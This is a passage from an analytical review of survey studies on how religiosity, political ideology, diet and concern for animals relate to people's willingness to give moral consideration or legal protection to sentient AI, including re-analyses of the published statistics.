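The published coefficients imply that believers and non-believers each made up at least 30% of the sample, so a shortage of either group does not explain these null results. As with gender, however, the sample was too small to rule out modest differences. The coefficients are adjusted for political orientation, which removes any association with support that religiosity shares with conservatism. They are not adjusted for techno-animism or substratism, so they include any effect religion has on support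 by making people more or less willing to see spirits in machines.

Pauketat and colleagues found that religiosity predicted some outcomes in the 2021 wave of AIMS. They describe age and gender as consistent predictors, and a vegan diet and exposure to stories and information about AI as especially predictive. Religiosity may have predicted AS Caution, which covers bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids as well as on sentient AI. Religious people might support these bans because they object to altering human nature, so a link between religiosity and AS Caution would not show that they care less about AI.

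Dreksler and colleagues found in 2024 that more religious members of the public were more in favour of regulating AI with subjective experience and of banning it. Regulation was popular overall, with 66% of the public wanting it immediately, while opinion on a government ban was divided, with 31% in favour and 41% against. Religious supporters of a ban may be concerned for people or for the AI, or they may think that humans should not create minds at all.

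In the same study, more religious AI researchers were slightly less inclined to say that an AI with subjective experience should be respected and treated the same as other people. This is the only directional result about how people should treat AI. It fits the view that religion reserves a special status for humans, but someone can reject equal treatment and still think that hurting such an AI would be wrong, just as most people who oppose cruelty to dogs don't regard dogs as their equals. The finding is exploratory, like the study's other regression results, and religious AI researchers who answer surveys about subjective experience may not resemble other religious people.

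Dreksler and colleagues do not mention a corresponding result for the public. As with age, this omission is not evidence that religious and non-religious Americans agree about protecting AI.

### Attitudes to robots

Findings on whether people like robots are more consistent. Webster and Ivanov cite earlier studies in which more religious people had more negative views of robots in general, social robots and autonomous vehicles. From March 2018 to October 2019, they surveyed 1,263 people in about a hundred countries. Respondents rated their attitudes to robots in general, service robots, and service robots in travel and tourism from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive).

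More religious respondents were less positive about robots, with a standardised coefficient of −.077, which corresponds to 0.6% of the variance. Webster and Ivanov also sorted respondents into three groups by religiosity. The least religious gave robots in general an average of 5.41, the middle group 5.15 and the most religious 5.17, so all three groups liked robots on the whole. The middle group was the least positive about service robots, so attitudes did not worsen steadily as religiosity rose. Any divide seems to be between people with little or no religion and everyone else.

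Even this small difference may not be due to religion. Webster and Ivanov recruited respondents through email and social media, and religiosity varied greatly by country. Bulgarians made up a fifth of the sample, and half of them were in the least religious group. The regressions control for gender, age, education and wealth but not for country, so a difference between Bulgarians and other nationalities could look like an effect of religion.

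The coefficient shrank to −.010 when Webster and Ivanov controlled for beliefs about robots' social benefits and dehumanising effects. They conclude that religiosity is not a vital factor. This conclusion may be premature, because religion could affect attitudes through these beliefs. A person whose faith emphasises human fellowship may be more likely to agree that "Robots will hurt our human relationships in society", and controlling for that answer would hide the influence of their faith.

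These findings are only indirect evidence about moral consideration, because liking something is different from granting it moral standing. People can be enthusiastic about robots that clean hotel rooms because they see them as tools to which they owe nothing. They can also fear or dislike a being and still think it has rights, as many do with violent criminals. In AIMS 2021, Pauketat and colleagues found that most respondents thought AI might harm people in the United States and most thought sentient AIs deserve respect. People who feel more positively about AI tend to give it more moral consideration, but a weak association between religiosity and liking robots implies at most a weak association between religiosity and moral consideration through those feelings.

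Webster and Ivanov's robot survey helps show how little Pauketat and Anthis's null results can rule out. The least and most religious groups in the survey differed by about 0.17 standard deviations in their attitudes to robots in general. If religious and non-religious Americans differed that much in their moral consideration of AI, a study the size of Pauketat and Anthis's would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference.

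### Souls and human uniqueness

The religious argument against AI moral standing is that only beings with souls have moral standing, or at least full moral standing, and that machines cannot have souls. On this view, AI cannot have full moral standing, however intelligent it becomes. For this argument to produce a negative association between religiosity and support for AI moral consideration in surveys, religious people must be more likely than others to accept both premises.

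The first premise is doubtful as a description of how people think. In AIMS 2021, Americans gave animals more moral consideration than sentient AI, and many who support protecting animals presumably don't believe that animals have souls like those of humans. A believer who denies that AI has a soul could therefore still give it some moral consideration, as they might an animal. Dreksler and colleagues asked how much various capacities contribute to a being's claim to moral consideration. Among the public, 44% said that emotions contribute a great deal, 42% said the same of self-awareness, and 39% of free will. The options did not include a soul, so the survey cannot show whether believers would have rated it above these capacities.

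The second premise does not follow from believing in God, since someone who thinks that God gives humans souls could accept that God might give one to a machine. Pauketat and Anthis's discarded item offers a rough test of whether belief in human spirits makes people deny spirits to technology. Cronbach's alpha was .68 for the four items of the original techno-animism scale and .77 for the three they kept. For a scale of k items, alpha is related to the average correlation between items, r̄, by

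α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄).

This gives an average correlation of about .35 among the four items and .53 among the three. Four items form six pairs, three of which involve the discarded item, so its average correlation with the others was about

(6 × .35 − 3 × .53) / 3 ≈ .17.

The calculation assumes that the items had similar spreads. The correlation is weakly positive, whereas it should be negative if belief in human spirits led people to reject techno-animism. Part of the correlation may come from respondents who tend to agree with any statement. Respondents could also accept one of the retained items, that the boundaries between humanity, nature and technology are vague, without believing in spirits. The result is still evidence against the idea that people who believe in a human soul typically think machines must lack one.

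Another version of the argument holds that feeling requires a soul, so AI cannot suffer. Many Americans doubt that machines will ever feel. When Dreksler and colleagues asked when AI would more likely than not have various capacities, 52% of the public answered "never" for emotions and 35% for free will, compared with 26% and 25% of AI researchers. If this doubt were mainly religious, one would expect religious people to think that AI with subjective experience is further off, but religiosity did not predict the public's forecasts. However, about half of respondents were asked for the years by which such an AI would exist with a given probability, so they could not answer "never", as one would expect someone who thinks machines cannot have souls to do. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would never have subjective experience, and relating those estimates to religiosity would be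 a better test.

People can believe in human uniqueness without believing in souls. A Christian may think that God made humans in his image, while an atheist may think that language or moral reasoning sets humans apart. Pauketat and Anthis cite research in which people who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were more likely to deny that AI has emotions and had more negative attitudes to AI. But if atheists are nearly as likely as believers to think humans are unique, this link would produce little or no association between religiosity and scepticism about AI.

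Religious leaders can also oppose AI rights without mentioning souls. A leader might warn that legal personhood for AI would obscure human responsibility, for example because a company might try to blame an AI for harm the company had caused. An atheist could share this concern. Someone who accepts the argument can still think it wrong to torture a sentient AI, because the argument is about legal status and accountability rather than whether the AI's interests matter.

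A religious leader's teaching does not show what believers think, because they may not know of it or may disagree with it. The results above are also not broken down by religion.

### Compassion, stewardship and spirits in objects

Many religions teach compassion for strangers and outcasts. If this teaching widens believers' moral circles, and if people with wider circles include AI in them, religiosity should raise support for AI moral consideration. Pauketat and Anthis's moral expansiveness scale is a reasonable test of whether religious people have wider circles, since it includes refugees, murderers and people of a different religion. Religious respondents scored 0.88 points higher out of 36, but the difference was not significant.

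Even if that difference is real, the second step is weak. Moral expansiveness correlated at .30 with support for AI rights policies, so a gap of 0.18 standard deviations in expansiveness would predict a gap of only about 0.05 standard deviations in policy support. The contribution of compassion for humans and animals is probably smaller still, because the expansiveness scale includes robots and AI, which raises its correlation with policy support.

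Stewardship is the idea that humans hold the natural world in trust and must take care of it. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who gave more moral consideration to the environment also tended to give more to sentient AI, as one would expect if a sense of stewardship extended to machines. The finding does not show that religious people have more of this concern, or that it comes from their religion. It is also unclear what stewardship implies about AI, since a believer may think that it covers only what God created, or that people have a special responsibility for any sentient being they make.

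The argument from animism applies to particular traditions rather than to religion in general. Scholars have suggested that techno-animism in Japan arose from Shinto beliefs combined with the development of human-like social robots. In their review of earlier research, Dreksler and colleagues also mention studies in which people from countries such as China and Japan attributed more mind to robots than people from Western countries did. But these countries differ from Western ones in many ways besides religion, including how people encounter robots, and people can attribute a mind to a robot without thinking they owe it anything.

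Techno-animism is among the better predictors of support for AI moral consideration in the American surveys. Few Americans practise Shinto, so the belief may have little to do with organised religion. Pauketat and Anthis cite a study in which children under 12 expressed techno-animist beliefs after interacting with a robot. Some people may therefore come to see a spirit in machines by interacting with them, whether or not their religion teaches it. A measure that only separates religious from non-religious people would miss techno-animism among the non-religious, and would group believers who find spirits in objects with believers who think that only humans have souls.

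## Political ideology

Researchers usually measure political ideology by asking survey respondents to place themselves on a scale from left to right or, in the United States, from liberal to conservative. They can also ask which party respondents support. Psychologists sometimes measure social dominance orientation, a preference for a hierarchy in which some groups dominate others. Pauketat and Anthis measured it with four items, including "Having some groups on top really benefits everybody".

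Ideological self-identification, party affiliation and social dominance orientation can give different results. A libertarian who wants lower taxes and a churchgoer who wants to preserve tradition may both call themselves conservative, yet disagree about whether a machine could have rights. Party affiliation reflects loyalty as well as belief. Voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust on unfamiliar issues, so a gap between parties can open quickly once politicians disagree. Social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy among groups, is closer to a motive. People who like hierarchies might want humans above machines, but people who think all humans are equal can also rank every human above every robot.

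The main results all rely on self-reported ideology. Martínez and Winter offered seven labels from "strongly liberal" to "strongly conservative", Pauketat and Anthis used a seven-point scale, AIMS used a five-point scale, and Dreksler and colleagues used a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right).

### Why liberals might be more supportive

In 2019, Adam Waytz and colleagues published evidence that liberals extend moral consideration more universally than conservatives, including to nonhumans. Pauketat and colleagues cite this work in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* and add that liberals tend to rely most on moral values concerned with harm and fairness. If people think of AI as another being distant from themselves, liberals should be more willing than conservatives to include it in the moral circle.

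But people can also think of AI as a corporate product, and someone who distrusts large companies might suspect that rights for AI would mainly benefit its owners. Martínez and Winter's respondents thought that the law protects corporations more than any of the other eight groups in the survey, and wanted corporations to have the least protection. AI can also seem to threaten jobs or human uniqueness, and it isn't obvious which side of politics would feel more threatened.

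In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) showed 1,163 Americans pairs of artificial beings with randomly varied features and asked which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Participants were 9.9 percentage points less likely to choose a being that worked for a business than one designed for social companionship. This probably reflects greater concern for companions rather than hostility to business, because the gap was similar for beings designed for entertainment (11.5 points) and subjects of scientific experiments (8.2 points).

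Participants were also 17.6 percentage points more likely to choose a highly cooperative being than one that did not cooperate at all. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as threatening, and so give the most moral consideration to AI with good intentions towards humans. If so, a person who cares about distant strangers and animals may still not extend moral consideration to an AI they regard as hostile.

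### Legal protection, personhood and standing

*Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* provides the most direct test of ideology. Martínez and Winter compared their 1,061 respondents' answers about general legal protection, personhood and standing (the right to bring a lawsuit) by political self-placement. Liberals favoured significantly more protection than conservatives and were significantly more likely to endorse personhood, but the two groups did not differ significantly on standing.

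The paper does not give separate averages for liberals and conservatives, but its statistics allow rough estimates of the gaps.

| Outcome for sentient AI | All respondents | p-value for ideology | Strongly liberal minus strongly conservative | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal protection (0 to 100) | 50 | .000015 | 14 points | 7 to 20 |
| Personhood | 33% | .007 | 13 percentage points | 4 to 22 |
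| Standing | 35% | .226 | 6 percentage points, if liberals are more supportive | −4 to 15 |

For personhood, the published coefficient is .098 per step on the seven-step political scale. It comes from a logistic regression, which models the odds of endorsement (the share who endorse divided by the share who don't). Each step towards the liberal end multiplies the odds by e^0.098, or about 1.10. Strong liberals and strong conservatives are six steps apart, so their odds differ by a factor of

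e^(6 × 0.098) ≈ 1.8.

If a third of centrists endorse personhood, this implies that about 40% of strong liberals and 27% of strong conservatives do, so most people in even the strongly liberal group do not endorse it.

The published coefficient for general protection, 47.92, must be a mistake. It would put strong liberals and strong conservatives 288 points apart on a 100-point scale. It is probably the intercept, which is the model's predicted rating for a centrist. The p-value is still informative, because in a sample of this size it corresponds to a t-statistic (a coefficient divided by its standard error) of about 4.35. The correlation between liberalism and desired protection is then about

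r = 4.35 / √(4.35² + 1,059) ≈ .13.

This is small by Cohen's convention and corresponds to less than 2% of the variance. The standard error in the personhood model implies that the spread of political views is about 1.8 steps, which makes the difference a little over 2 points per step. By comparison, respondents rated animals 23 points higher on average than sentient AI, so whether the being was an animal or an AI mattered more than the respondent's politics.

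Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion influences judgements about standing less than judgements about personhood or general protection. This is possible, but the data are weak evidence for it. If liberals were more supportive of standing, the confidence interval would include a gap as large as the one for personhood. A significant result for one outcome and a non-significant result for another do not show that the two associations differ.

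Martínez and Winter also did not control for age or religiosity. Conservatives are older and more religious on average, so age and religiosity could explain part of the gap. The other studies did control for them.

### Fairness and social hierarchy

Pauketat and Anthis found that more conservative respondents scored higher on moral exclusion (standardised coefficient .17). Each step on their seven-point political scale corresponded to 0.16 points on the seven-point exclusion scale, so very liberal and very conservative people would differ by about one point (95% CI 0.2 to 1.7). FDR correction raised the p-value to .055, which is only slightly weaker evidence than a value just below the usual .05 threshold. The direction agrees with Martínez and Winter's results. However, the sample leaned liberal, so the estimate for very conservative people depends on few respondents.

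Political orientation did not predict perceptions of mind in future AI (β = −.01) or moral expansiveness (β = −.02). The result for mind perception suggests that greater scepticism about machine minds does not explain why conservatives are less supportive. They may instead differ from liberals over what people would owe to an AI that had a mind.

The result for moral expansiveness is more surprising, since the theory is about the breadth of the moral circle. One explanation is that Pauketat and Anthis added up ratings for all twelve entities. If conservatives give more concern to family and neighbours while liberals give more to refugees and chimpanzees, their totals could be the same. Comparing ratings of near and distant entities would be a better test. The study could also have missed a real difference, since the confidence interval allows for a gap of up to 2.6 points out of 36 between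 the political extremes, or about half a standard deviation.

Social dominance orientation did not predict future mind perception (coefficient −.10), moral expansiveness (−.02) or moral exclusion (.02). Pauketat and Anthis entered it after political orientation, so these results show only that it adds little predictive power beyond political orientation.

Social dominance orientation also had a correlation of only .16 with substratism, a figure that does not depend on the order in which predictors were entered. Earlier research had found a moderate correlation between social dominance orientation and speciesism, the tendency to value beings less because of their species. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that prejudice against non-biological beings may be psychologically separate from a preference for social hierarchy.

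The sample's low scores could also have weakened the correlation, since the average for social dominance was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7. A standard correction shows how much this might matter. If scores in the general population were u times as spread out, and the underlying relationship were the same, the correlation would be

r′ = u r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If scores were 1.5 times as spread out (u = 1.5), the correlation would rise from r = .16 to about r′ = .24. So even a much more varied sample would probably show only a weak to moderate association. Many people who dislike hierarchy among humans seem to accept a hierarchy between humans and machines.

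### Protection for AI with subjective experience

In their 2024 survey, Dreksler and colleagues found that members of the public who were further to the right politically were less likely to think an AI with subjective experience should have legal protection from harm, personal care and protection, or computing rights. AI researchers further to the right were also slightly less supportive of legal protection and care. In both samples, right-wing respondents were less likely to say that society should protect such an AI's welfare for its own sake.

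The ideological difference seems to include moral consideration and not just views about the law. In the public sample, people further to the right were less in favour of immediately regulating AI with subjective experience and more in favour of never regulating it. A dislike of regulation might explain opposition to legal protection, but a preference for small government does not readily explain why these people were also less supportive of caring for an AI or of protecting its welfare for its own sake. These exploratory results are also less likely to be due to chance because two separately recruited samples showed the same pattern.

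The same survey provides some evidence that people do not treat AI as a corporate product. Right-wing respondents were more supportive of protecting the welfare of businesses, especially among AI researchers. If respondents had seen an AI with subjective experience as an extension of the company that built it, those on the right would probably have been more protective of the AI too, but they were less protective of it. However, the question told respondents to assume that the AI had its own experiences, which may have led them to disregard who owned it. Attitudes to companies could have more influence on how people think about today's chatbots.

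Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey supplement 2023* reports that political orientation was one of the most consistent predictors of attitudes in its sample, along with age, gender, religiosity and exposure to stories about AI. The supplement covers AI risk and regulation as well as moral questions, so this finding supports a link between politics and opinions about AI in general more than it supports any particular claim about moral consideration.

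### Forecasts about the treatment of sentient AI

In *World-Making*, Pauketat and colleagues found that, after FDR correction, political orientation was the only demographic characteristic that predicted all six forecasts about a future with widespread sentient AI. The 2,401 AIMS respondents had rated the forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The regressions controlled for other demographic characteristics, survey year, experience with AI and beliefs about it.

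The table gives the size of each association. The last column, calculated from the unstandardised coefficients, estimates the gap between self-described very liberal and very conservative people.

| Forecast for a world with sentient AI | Average | β for conservatism | Very liberal minus very conservative (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exploit AI for its labour | 3.25 | −.07 | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.48) |
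| People treat AI cruelly | 2.79 | −.07 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Scientists use AI as research subjects | 3.43 | −.06 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | −.09 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 | −.11 | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.60) |
| It is important to reduce the share of unhappy AI | 3.05 | −.11 | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) |

People can expect sentient AI to be treated cruelly without approving of the cruelty. If these answers expressed approval, liberals would be more in favour of both cruelty to AI and advocacy against it. More plausibly, liberals are readier to see sentient AI as a potential victim that would need defending.

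The forecasts about welfare, advocacy and unhappiness are closer to moral judgements. Someone who says that advocacy is "necessary" normally thinks something is wrong with how AI is treated. These forecasts also have the largest political coefficients, as one would expect if liberals were more concerned about AI. But some respondents may have interpreted even these questions as asking what society would come to believe, and someone who thinks the debate over AI welfare is absurd could still predict that it will be a major issue.

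Political orientation predicts all six forecasts, but the forecasts are correlated with one another (.41 to .80), so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. For example, people who expected more cruelty also tended to expect AI welfare to be more important (.58). Some respondents may have found the scenario easier to take seriously and given higher ratings throughout. If liberals were more likely to do this, political orientation would predict every forecast even without an ideological difference in concern for AI.

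The study also helps test whether conservatives differ because they find AI more threatening. Conservatism correlated at .17 with perceived threat, and at .17 with support for bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. However, threat explains little of the political difference in forecasts. For the advocacy forecast, the correlation with conservatism was −.14, and the coefficient was still −.11 after Pauketat and colleagues controlled for threat, support for bans and the other variables. Perceived threat had a coefficient of −.06, so its contribution to the political difference is only about

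.17 × −.06 ≈ −.01.

Beliefs about AI minds also explain little of the link between political ideology and support for AI moral consideration. Conservatism correlated at −.05 with perceiving mind in current AI and at .03 with anthropomorphism, so Americans on the left and right have, on average, similar impressions of what machines can feel. The mind perception result agrees with Pauketat and Anthis's null result and comes from a sample more than eight times as large and much less liberal.

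### Whether AI rights are becoming a partisan issue

An issue becomes partisan when supporters of rival parties hold opposing views, often because their leaders do. A small difference between liberals and conservatives isn't enough. Evidence of a trend would have to show the political gap growing from one survey to the next.

The *World-Making* regressions can't show this, even though they cover two years, because they estimate a single political coefficient for both. Testing for a change requires an interaction term:

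support = b₀ + b₁ × conservatism + b₂ × year + b₃ × conservatism × year.

The coefficient b₃ measures how much the association between conservatism and support changes each year. If b₁ and b₃ were both negative, conservatives were already less supportive and the gap was widening. Replacing conservatism with party affiliation would test for partisanship more directly.

A gradual change would be hard to detect even with large surveys. With the roughly 1,200 respondents in each of the 2021 and 2023 waves, a correlation of .10 would have to grow to about .18 for the increase to be statistically significant. Martínez and Winter's results from 2021 and Dreksler and colleagues' from 2024 both show less support for legal protection on the right, but the two surveys used different questions and political scales, so comparing them can't establish whether the gap grew.

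Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen by 11 points since 2021. If conservatives make up a third of respondents and nobody else changed their minds, agreement among conservatives would have had to fall by 33 points. A decline across the political spectrum is more plausible, but it could still have been uneven. For example, a fall of 15 points among conservatives and 9 among everyone else would also have lowered the total by 11, and would have widened the gap between them by 6.

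Up to 2024, attitudes to AI did not divide neatly into liberal and conservative positions. Conservatives in AIMS were more supportive of banning sentient AI and human-machine hybrids, while right-wing respondents in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were more opposed to immediate regulation. Someone can hold both views, disliking regulation in general but still wanting to forbid a technology that alters human nature. But the combination would make it hard to predict a person's view of AI policy from their politics alone.

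A larger divide could develop over whom to believe about AI minds. Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise should count in determining whether an AI has subjective experience. Members of the public who were further to the right gave less weight to neuroscientists and psychologists, moral philosophers, and philosophers of mind. If such experts announced that an AI could suffer, liberals might be more likely than conservatives to believe them, and the two sides could then disagree about the facts as well as about what people owe to a sentient machine.

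## Attitudes to animals and a wider moral circle

People who already care about beings unlike themselves might find it easier to care about AI. Animals are the obvious comparison because most people accept that they can suffer but disagree about how much this matters. Researchers measure attitudes to animals and the breadth of people's moral circles in four main ways.

AIMS measures stated concern for animals by asking respondents how much they agree that "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and that animal welfare is among the world's most important social issues. Pauketat and colleagues scored each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the two. They also asked matching questions about AI and the environment, which allows direct comparisons.

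Diet reflects behaviour as well as opinion, but people also avoid meat for health, religious or financial reasons. Pauketat and Anthis coded meat-eaters as 0 and people with dietary restrictions as 1. The AIMS survey distinguishes vegans from vegetarians, pescatarians and people with some restrictions.

Caviola et al. (2018) treat speciesism, the tendency to value a being less because of its species, as a form of prejudice that psychologists can study much like prejudice between human groups. They measure it by asking respondents how much they agree with statements that rank humans above animals, and a higher average score means less concern for animals. Pauketat (2021), in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience*, notes that people who score high on speciesism also tend to score high on racism and sexism. Both AIMS and Pauketat and Anthis's survey measured substratism,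 the counterpart of speciesism for machines, but not speciesism itself.

On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people place beings in an inner circle of moral concern (3 points), an outer circle (2), the fringes (1) or outside the moral boundary (0). Pauketat and Anthis added up the points for twelve beings, six of them human. A person could score above the sample's average of 17.29 without showing any concern for nonhumans, because putting all six kinds of human in the inner circle and everything else outside the boundary gives 18.

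### A general tendency, or concern for living things

One hypothesis is that people differ in how readily they include other beings of any kind in their moral circle, so those who care about refugees and chickens will also tend to care about robots. In a review of research on moral spillover (the transfer of moral attitudes or behaviour from one setting to another), Manoli and Pauketat note that anti-slavery activists were among the first animal rights activists, which gives the hypothesis some support. Jaeger (2023), in *Prejudice across species lines*, found that generalised prejudice predicts people's attitudes, emotions and behaviour towards animal exploitation, so prejudice also seems to extend to other species.

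The rival hypothesis is that people care about animals because animals are alive and can feel. Someone who rescues hens because hens suffer has no reason to worry about a machine they think is incapable of feeling. They may even see concern for machines as a distraction from real suffering.

If people care about animals because animals can feel, they should also care about an AI that a survey describes as sentient. That description should make little difference to them if they care about animals because animals are alive.

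People in general do respond to such descriptions. *Mental Models of Autonomy* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,702 people that described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient raised moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did, which suggests that many people treat feeling as a reason for concern even in a machine. A test of the rival hypothesis would also have to compare how much the sentient description affects people who care a great deal about animals and people who don't.

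### Concern for animals, the environment and AI

In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues found that concern for animals, the environment and sentient AI all correlated positively with one another. They suggest that moral consideration may spill over from one kind of being to another.

Their comparison of the three answers about the moral circle makes it possible to estimate how closely those answers go together. About 24% of the variation depends on which of the three the question was about. Another 42% comes from people who gave generally high or generally low answers, and the remaining 34% from more particular preferences, such as caring unusually strongly about animals. The average correlation among the three answers is then

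r̄ = (.42 − .34/2) / (.42 + .34) ≈ .33.

The same calculation gives about .30 for the three answers about welfare as a social issue. With Sentience Institute's published statistics for 2023, it gives .30 for the moral circle and .28 for welfare.

These averages probably overstate the link between animals and AI, because they include the link between animals and the environment. Both reports adjust their tests for differences in how closely the answers are related. If the three answers had similar spreads, and animals and the environment were the most closely related pair, the size of the adjustment would imply a correlation of roughly .55 to .65 for that pair. AI's average correlation with the other two would then be only about .13 to .18.

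That is small by Cohen's convention, though single questions are noisy measures. If 60% of the variation in each answer reflected a stable attitude, a correlation of .15 between the answers would correspond to

.15 / .60 = .25

between the attitudes themselves. This is larger than the typical association with age, gender or politics, but it leaves room for many animal lovers who are indifferent to AI.

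Concern for animals and concern for AI can be positively correlated even if almost everyone puts animals first. Pauketat and colleagues found much lower agreement with including sentient AI in the moral circle than with including animals or the environment. Whether a question was about AI, animals or the environment accounted for 24% of the variation in the moral circle answers and 34% in the welfare answers. The 2023 figures were similar, at 25% and 29%. People also seem to have firmer views about animals than about AI. On average, 4% chose "No opinion" on the animal questions, compared with 17% on questions about the treatment of sentient AI.

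### Vegans and other dietary groups

Pauketat and colleagues identify a vegan diet as one of the leading predictors of moral consideration of AI in the 2021 data. They see this as support for the idea that moral concern for animals spills over to AI, since vegans usually feel an obligation to animals but need not feel one to machines.

The result depends on very few vegans. *World-Making* combines the 2021 and 2023 waves, and its standard errors imply that about 35 of the 2,401 respondents were vegan. If vegans were equally common in both years, the 2021 sample included about 18. With so few, the gap between vegans and meat-eaters has to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant, and significant estimates from so small a group tend to exaggerate the true difference.

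Even a large gap between vegans and everyone else would explain little of the variation in the public's views. If vegans make up 1.5% of a sample and score 0.8 standard deviations higher than everyone else, veganism accounts for less than 1% of the variance, by the formula used earlier for generations.

The combined data do not show that vegans are consistently more concerned about AI. In Pauketat and colleagues' regressions, the only significant dietary difference in the six forecasts was that vegans expected less cruelty to sentient AI than meat-eaters did, by 0.62 points on a five-point scale (95% CI 0.27 to 0.97). People who object to how humans treat farm animals might be expected to predict more cruelty. Vegans may be more optimistic about moral progress, or the few in the sample may have been unusual. Vegans and meat-eaters did not differ significantly in the forecasts closer to moral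 judgements, which concerned AI welfare, the need for advocacy and the importance of reducing unhappiness. But these regressions control for beliefs about AI minds, so they would miss any effect that veganism has through those beliefs.

Pauketat and Anthis found no significant association between dietary restriction and future mind perception (β = .08), moral expansiveness (.07) or moral exclusion (−.04). All three coefficients point towards slightly more consideration among people with restrictions, with gaps of 0.22, 0.19 and 0.11 standard deviations. The confidence intervals for the first two gaps extend to about half a standard deviation. The coefficients also imply that only about one respondent in six had dietary restrictions. This group may have included both vegans with strong moral convictions and people who avoided red meat on medical advice.

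These null results are therefore compatible with a real difference between vegans and everyone else. The wording of the questions may also matter. If vegans object to causing suffering, they should stand out more on the AIMS questions about sentient AI than on Pauketat and Anthis's questions about AI in general. But the two surveys also grouped diets differently and recruited different kinds of people, so comparing them can't show that the wording is responsible.

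### Which beings people group together

People's ratings of different beings on the Moral Expansiveness Scale correlate only weakly. The scale's Cronbach's alpha is .80, which for twelve items implies an average correlation of about .25 between the ratings of two beings. If people had a single tendency to include others, these correlations should be stronger.

Pauketat and Anthis used factor analysis to find which ratings go together. The table gives each being's loadings, which indicate how strongly its rating is tied to a group of answers after accounting for the other groups. They treated loadings of .35 or more as meaningful. They named the groups comfortable expansion, novel expansion and practical consideration. The last group consists mainly of answers about fairness, activism and policy towards AI.

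| Being | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | .13 | −.11 | .00 |
| Neighbour | .70 | −.09 | −.06 |
| Person of a different religion | .78 | −.05 | −.04 |
| Charity worker | .70 | −.03 | .01 |
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Murderer | .43 | −.03 | .01 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
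| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |

Moral concern for chimpanzees and chickens groups with concern for refugees and neighbours, while concern for robots and AI groups with concern for apple trees. This counts against a single tendency that covers everything from neighbours to machines. It also counts against being alive as the dividing line, since apple trees are alive but group with robots. Few people think apple trees or robots feel anything, which fits the version of the rival hypothesis based on feeling. But both are also unusual things to have moral concern for, so the grouping may simply reflect a willingness to give unconventional answers.

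The two animals' loadings on novel expansion give the general hypothesis some support. They are .26 and .28, below the threshold but well above those of any human. There may be a weak tendency to include nonhumans that is distinct from a tendency to include unfamiliar or disliked people.

Total scores on the scale correlated only weakly with the other outcomes, mostly between .16 and .30 in absolute value. These correlations would probably be weaker without the ratings of robots and AI.

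Pauketat and Anthis measured global citizenship with items about responsibility for global issues and identifying with the world more than one's country. Global citizenship predicted moral expansiveness (β = .23). It was also associated with perceiving more mind in future AI (.16) and with less moral exclusion of AI (−.16), but neither result remained significant after FDR correction. People with a broad sense of obligation to humanity may be a little more open to AI, but the evidence is much clearer for their attitudes to other beings.

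Pauketat and Anthis also sorted respondents into three clusters, using their moral consideration scores and their emotions towards AI. The 63 people in the most inclusive cluster scored higher on moral expansiveness, mind perception and support for AI rights. This is weak evidence of a general tendency, because sorting people on positively correlated measures usually produces a high, a middle and a low group. Most of the measures were about AI, so expansiveness had little influence on how people were sorted.

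### Why diet predicted donations

In Pauketat and Anthis's study, dietary restriction was the strongest predictor of how much of a $2 bonus respondents donated. It was not the strongest predictor of any other outcome, and the choice of charities explains the difference. Of the five organisations on offer, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund received the most. Mercy For Animals campaigns for farmed animals, so people who avoid animal products are likely to support it. A vegetarian who regarded robots as mere appliances would have had just as much reason to donate.

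Separating donations by recipient would be more informative, although the average gift was so small that few people can have given much to the three less popular organisations. A better test would let people donate to an animal charity, a charity working only on AI welfare, or both. If the general hypothesis is right, people who give more to one will also give more to the other.

### The habit of agreeing

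Some survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. In the AIMS questions about animals, the environment and AI, respondents rate their agreement with statements, and agreeing always counts as more concern, so someone who agreed with every statement would appear to have a very wide moral circle. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that acquiescence, or a wish to give socially acceptable answers, could have affected their results.

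If a habit of agreeing accounts for a share s of the variation in each of two answers that are otherwise unrelated, the answers will correlate at s. A share of only 15% would therefore produce the whole estimated correlation between the single questions about animals and AI.

Other results from the same survey suggest that the habit of agreeing with statements was not that strong. Respondents also rated their agreement with bans on sentient AI and human-machine hybrids, so acquiescence should have produced a positive correlation between support for bans and moral consideration of sentient AI. The two were not correlated. Acquiescence could still have had an effect if people who care about AI dislike bans, because the two effects could cancel out. The vegan result is less open to this objection, because a habit of agreeing doesn't make someone report a vegan diet.

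Pauketat and Anthis's activism scale originally included three statements about campaigning against robots, such as signing a petition to protect people from harmful ones. They expected people who would campaign for robots to reject these statements, but those people tended to be more willing to campaign against robots too, so they dropped all three. They suggest that the mixture of statements confused respondents. Other possible explanations are acquiescence, which is a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, and a general taste for activism. Someone could also consistently want to protect robots and people from each other.

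Adding statements such as "Animals do not belong in the moral circle" would help separate concern from a general tendency to agree with survey statements. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between causes would also help, but it would make them trade animals off against AI and could hide a tendency to care about both.

### Tests of spillover

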